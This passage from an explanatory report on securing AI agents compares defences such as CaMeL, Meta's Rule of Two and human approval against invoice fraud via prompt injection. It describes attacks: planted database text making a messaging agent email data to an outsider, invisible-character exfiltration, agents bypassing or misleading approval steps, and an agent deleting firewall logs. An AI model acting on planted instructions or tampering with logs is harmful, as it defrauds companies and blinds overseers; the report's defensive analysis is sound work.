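| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with protected messages between agents |
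|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so these fixed attacks are too weak to show how much protection CaMeL adds to a recent model. The best argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

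When each agent ran its own CaMeL, all the attacks that got through exploited the messages between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent put the summary, including text an attacker had planted in the database, into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outsider. The fix is to send instructions and data separately and hide the data from the receiving agent's planning model. A company that uses one agent to read and another to make payments needs the same separation.

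On another benchmark, which has 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Protecting the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the model had to write its program before it had any data. For example, if an ordinary invoice agent reads in an email that an order arrived in two deliveries, it can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that case.

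### The Rule of Two

A company can apply a simpler test before it builds anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, allows an agent at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval. Because the third property includes changing things, the rule covers fraudulent payments and deleted records as well as data theft.

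The invoice agent has all three properties. The company could have it accept email only from trusted senders, but that doesn't help if the fraudster has taken over the supplier's real mailbox. It could cut off the agent's access to the finance system, but then the agent couldn't pay invoices. That leaves restricting payments to known accounts or having a person approve them.

Under the rule, a new session with an empty context counts as a fresh start. A session that loads memory from an earlier one doesn't, since that memory may be false and false memories are untrusted input too. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent less serious harm, such as a misleading answer, and that a user may approve a request without checking it.

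### The false bank details, design by design

| Design | What it stops | What it lets through | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool that uses only accounts on file | The false bank details | A false invoice, paid to the real supplier | Payments to new suppliers, or after a real change of bank, until someone updates the record |
| Action selector | Anything in the email, because the model never receives it | Fraud that deceives the employee making the request | Automatic reading of invoices |
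| Plan then execute | Extra actions, such as forwarding the mailbox | The false bank details | Steps that depend on what an email says |
| Map-reduce, returning only an invoice number and amount | The false bank details | A false amount | Invoices that need an explanation |
| Dual LLM | Extra actions | The false bank details | Steps for which the planning model needs the email's text |
| CaMeL without policies | Extra actions | The false bank details | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
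| CaMeL with a policy on recipients | Extra actions and the false bank details | A false amount, unless a policy covers it | Unanticipated steps and real changes of bank |
| Rule of Two, with human approval | Payments that nobody has approved | A fraudulent payment that someone approves | Fully automatic payment |

The fraudster wants the agent to do its normal job with a false account number, so preventing extra actions isn't enough. The designs that stop him prevent the agent from taking the account number from the email, which also blocks the correct number when an honest supplier has changed banks.

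To tell a genuine request from a fraudulent one, someone has to check the claim at its source. OpenAI notes that an employee would compare an invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, and an agent can do the same. If the bank details don't match, the record can't show which version is right. An employee should then call the supplier on a number the company had before the email arrived, because a reply to the email might go to the fraudster. If the supplier confirms the change, someone other than the person who approves payments can update the record.

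The impossibility argument doesn't apply once the company can check by phoning the supplier, though the call may delay an honest supplier's payment by a day or two. The check would still fail if the fraudster controlled the supplier's phone line or had an accomplice in its accounts department.

### When human approval works

Human approval suits decisions that are rare, hard to reverse and seriously harmful if wrong, if the approver can get information the agent doesn't have. A change of bank details meets all these conditions, while routine payments to known accounts usually don't.

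Suppose the company makes 200 payments a day. If an employee spends 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than four hours in a five-day week, and the employee is unlikely to notice much in 15 seconds. If two suppliers a week report new bank details, a ten-minute call to each takes 20 minutes in total and is far more likely to expose the fraud.

People who get frequent requests also learn to stop reading them. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. Experts have lapses of attention too. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

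Even an attentive person can approve something harmful if the request is misleading. An agent might ask for permission to pay a named supplier's September invoice for $18,400, with every detail correct, but leave out the new account number. Similarly, Cursor's approval box in Invariant Labs' test didn't show the stolen keys. Ordinary software should therefore write the request from the tool call and show the new account next to the one on file. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the system affected and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

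Some attacks leave nothing for the approver to notice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email can carry stolen data in invisible characters. A hijacked coding agent can also avoid an approval step by leaving harmful code for the developer to run later. A request that is easy to review on a computer may be hard to review through a voice assistant.

The six agencies advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, planted text that convinces the agent a payment is routine could lead it to skip approval.

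### Stopping an agent and tracing the damage

If the fraud succeeds anyway, the company needs to find out quickly. Simple rules in the payment system can raise an alert when an agent pays an account for the first time or pays a supplier soon after its details changed. These rules don't depend on a model's judgement, and these payments are rare enough for someone to investigate each one.

An investigator also needs a log. OpenAI says it should record at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, the relevant context, each tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. Keeping every email the agent read would make the cause of an incident easier to trace but would create another store of private data. OpenAI suggests keeping references to the material instead, which works only if the company also preserves the originals.

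The agent must not be able to change its own log. The agencies describe an agent with permission to install updates across a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review every request to delete a log before it is carried out.

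OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. For the invoice fraud, these could be:

1. **Stop.** Staff halt the agent and separately revoke its credentials. Ending a task may leave a valid credential with another service, and revoking a credential may not end work already in progress.
2. **Contain.** They block the fraudster's account in the payment system and look for other payments to it.
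3. **Recover.** They ask the bank to recall the money and restore the supplier's record. They also use the log to find the email, remove it from the agent's reach and delete any memories that came from it.
4. **Learn.** They test the repaired agent with the same kind of false claim before it resumes work.

A company can restore an earlier version of a record, but it may not be able to recover a payment, and it can't take back leaked data. Approval before the action therefore matters most for payments and disclosures. OpenAI also recommends practising the response to an attack before giving an agent broad autonomy, since staff may otherwise discover during a real one that they don't know how to revoke the agent's access.

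### Official advice and actual practice

The six agencies are more cautious than OpenAI. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. By that standard, an agent shouldn't pay invoices on its own. OpenAI, which sells agents, treats invoice processing as a reasonable use with the right controls. The agencies' caution seems justified for any agent that can choose where a payment goes, but less so for one that can only pay approved invoices to accounts on file, because that agent can do little harm even when an attacker deceives it.

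Both documents refer readers to OWASP, a software security nonprofit, for its 2026 list of the top ten risks for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also asked for outside views on securing agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common requests in the replies included least privilege, narrowly limited credentials, monitoring with a way to undo changes, and human oversight matched to the risk. Respondents also wanted a layer of fixed rules that doesn't rely on a model.

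The agencies and OpenAI broadly agree on what organizations should do, but they give no figures for how many do it. The available evidence is indirect and not encouraging, since agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.
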